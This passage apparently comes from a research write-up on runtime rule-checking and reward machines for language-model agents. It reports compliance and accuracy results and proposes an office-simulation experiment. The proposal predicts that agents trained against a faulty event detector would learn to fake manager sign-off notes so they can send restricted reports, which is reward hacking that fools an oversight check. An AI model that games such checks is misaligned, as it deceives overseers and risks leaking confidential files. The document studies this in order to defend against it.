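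| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 / 0.896 / 0.937 | 98.9% / 84.2% / 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 / 0.823 / 0.739 | 94.4% / 71.1% / 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 / 0.891 / 0.724 | 82.8% / 76.7% / 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. It also raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, but only because accuracy rose sharply for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Accuracy fell for the other five models. This fits the suspicion that some of the ordering rules were stricter than the tasks required, because blocking a harmless call can make a run fail that would have succeeded. Soft-block gave the lowest accuracy of the three settings for five models, since it ends the run and the agent can't recover.

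Other run-time systems have done better. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check each call against the log before running it. If the call would break a rule, such as "authenticate the user before opening an order", the model has to generate another. On customer-service tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed within the rules from 71.8% to 75.2%. Anand and colleagues use language models to turn a written manual into rules, and their program suggests a permitted next step when it blocks a call. On one set of office-style tasks, GPT-5.4 mini's chance of succeeding in all five attempts at a task rose from 62% to 77%.

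For the office, a run-time check could block every send while the machine is in Restricted, regardless of how the developer had trained the agent. But the check would depend on the same event detector as the reward, so a note that passes as a sign-off would allow sends as well as earn the reward.

### The experiment that is missing

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that combines one-step approval with a reward machine. Farquhar and colleagues used one-step approval without an automaton, and the experiments with reward machines used full-horizon training. Heath's public code for the camera task lets a developer choose the training horizon and the source of approval. The available sources are exact values, two kinds of deliberately flawed values and two learned classifiers, but not a reward machine.

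A developer could use that code for an easy first check, but the office task itself is probably the smallest experiment that would be informative about language-model agents. It needs a simulated office with tools for reading confidential and public files, asking a manager, writing a note, and sending or holding a report. The wording of the jobs and the number of harmless steps between the read and the send should vary. The developer would run two copies of the office machine, one using a detector that mistakes certain notes for sign-offs and the other using the simulator's record of what happened.

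Qwen3-4B would do as the learner. For one-step training, the model would propose 16 possible next calls from the same history. Each call would get its own immediate reward plus an approval score, and training would compare it only with the other 15. The approval must be a forecast, as in MONA. Four versions would be enough:

1. Full-horizon training on the rewards from the machine with the faulty detector.
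2. One-step training, with a forecast that the overseer looks up from that machine's memory state.
3. One-step training, with the same machine but an overseer that judges the proposed call itself.
4. One-step training, with an overseer that reads the whole transcript and has no machine.

According to the office calculations, the first two agents will learn to fake sign-offs and the third will learn to ask for real ones. The experiment is worth running because those calculations assume perfect learning. The fourth version tests whether the reward machine adds anything to a careful reading of the transcript.

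The developer should use the accurate machine to count both forbidden sends and permitted reports sent, because an agent that holds every report also makes no forbidden sends. Dividing each agent's reward by the best achievable reward, as Allchin does, would make jobs of different lengths comparable. The tests should also include jobs with a longer gap between the read and the send than any in training, to catch agents that only look back a few steps.

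Elkoussy and Perez's training run took about 13 days on one small computer, and the office jobs could be shorter than theirs, so computing time shouldn't be a serious obstacle. If the second agent faked sign-offs and the third didn't, developers would have direct evidence against basing forecasts on the recorded memory. If the fourth agent did as well as the third, even on the long jobs, developers would have little reason to build the reward machine.
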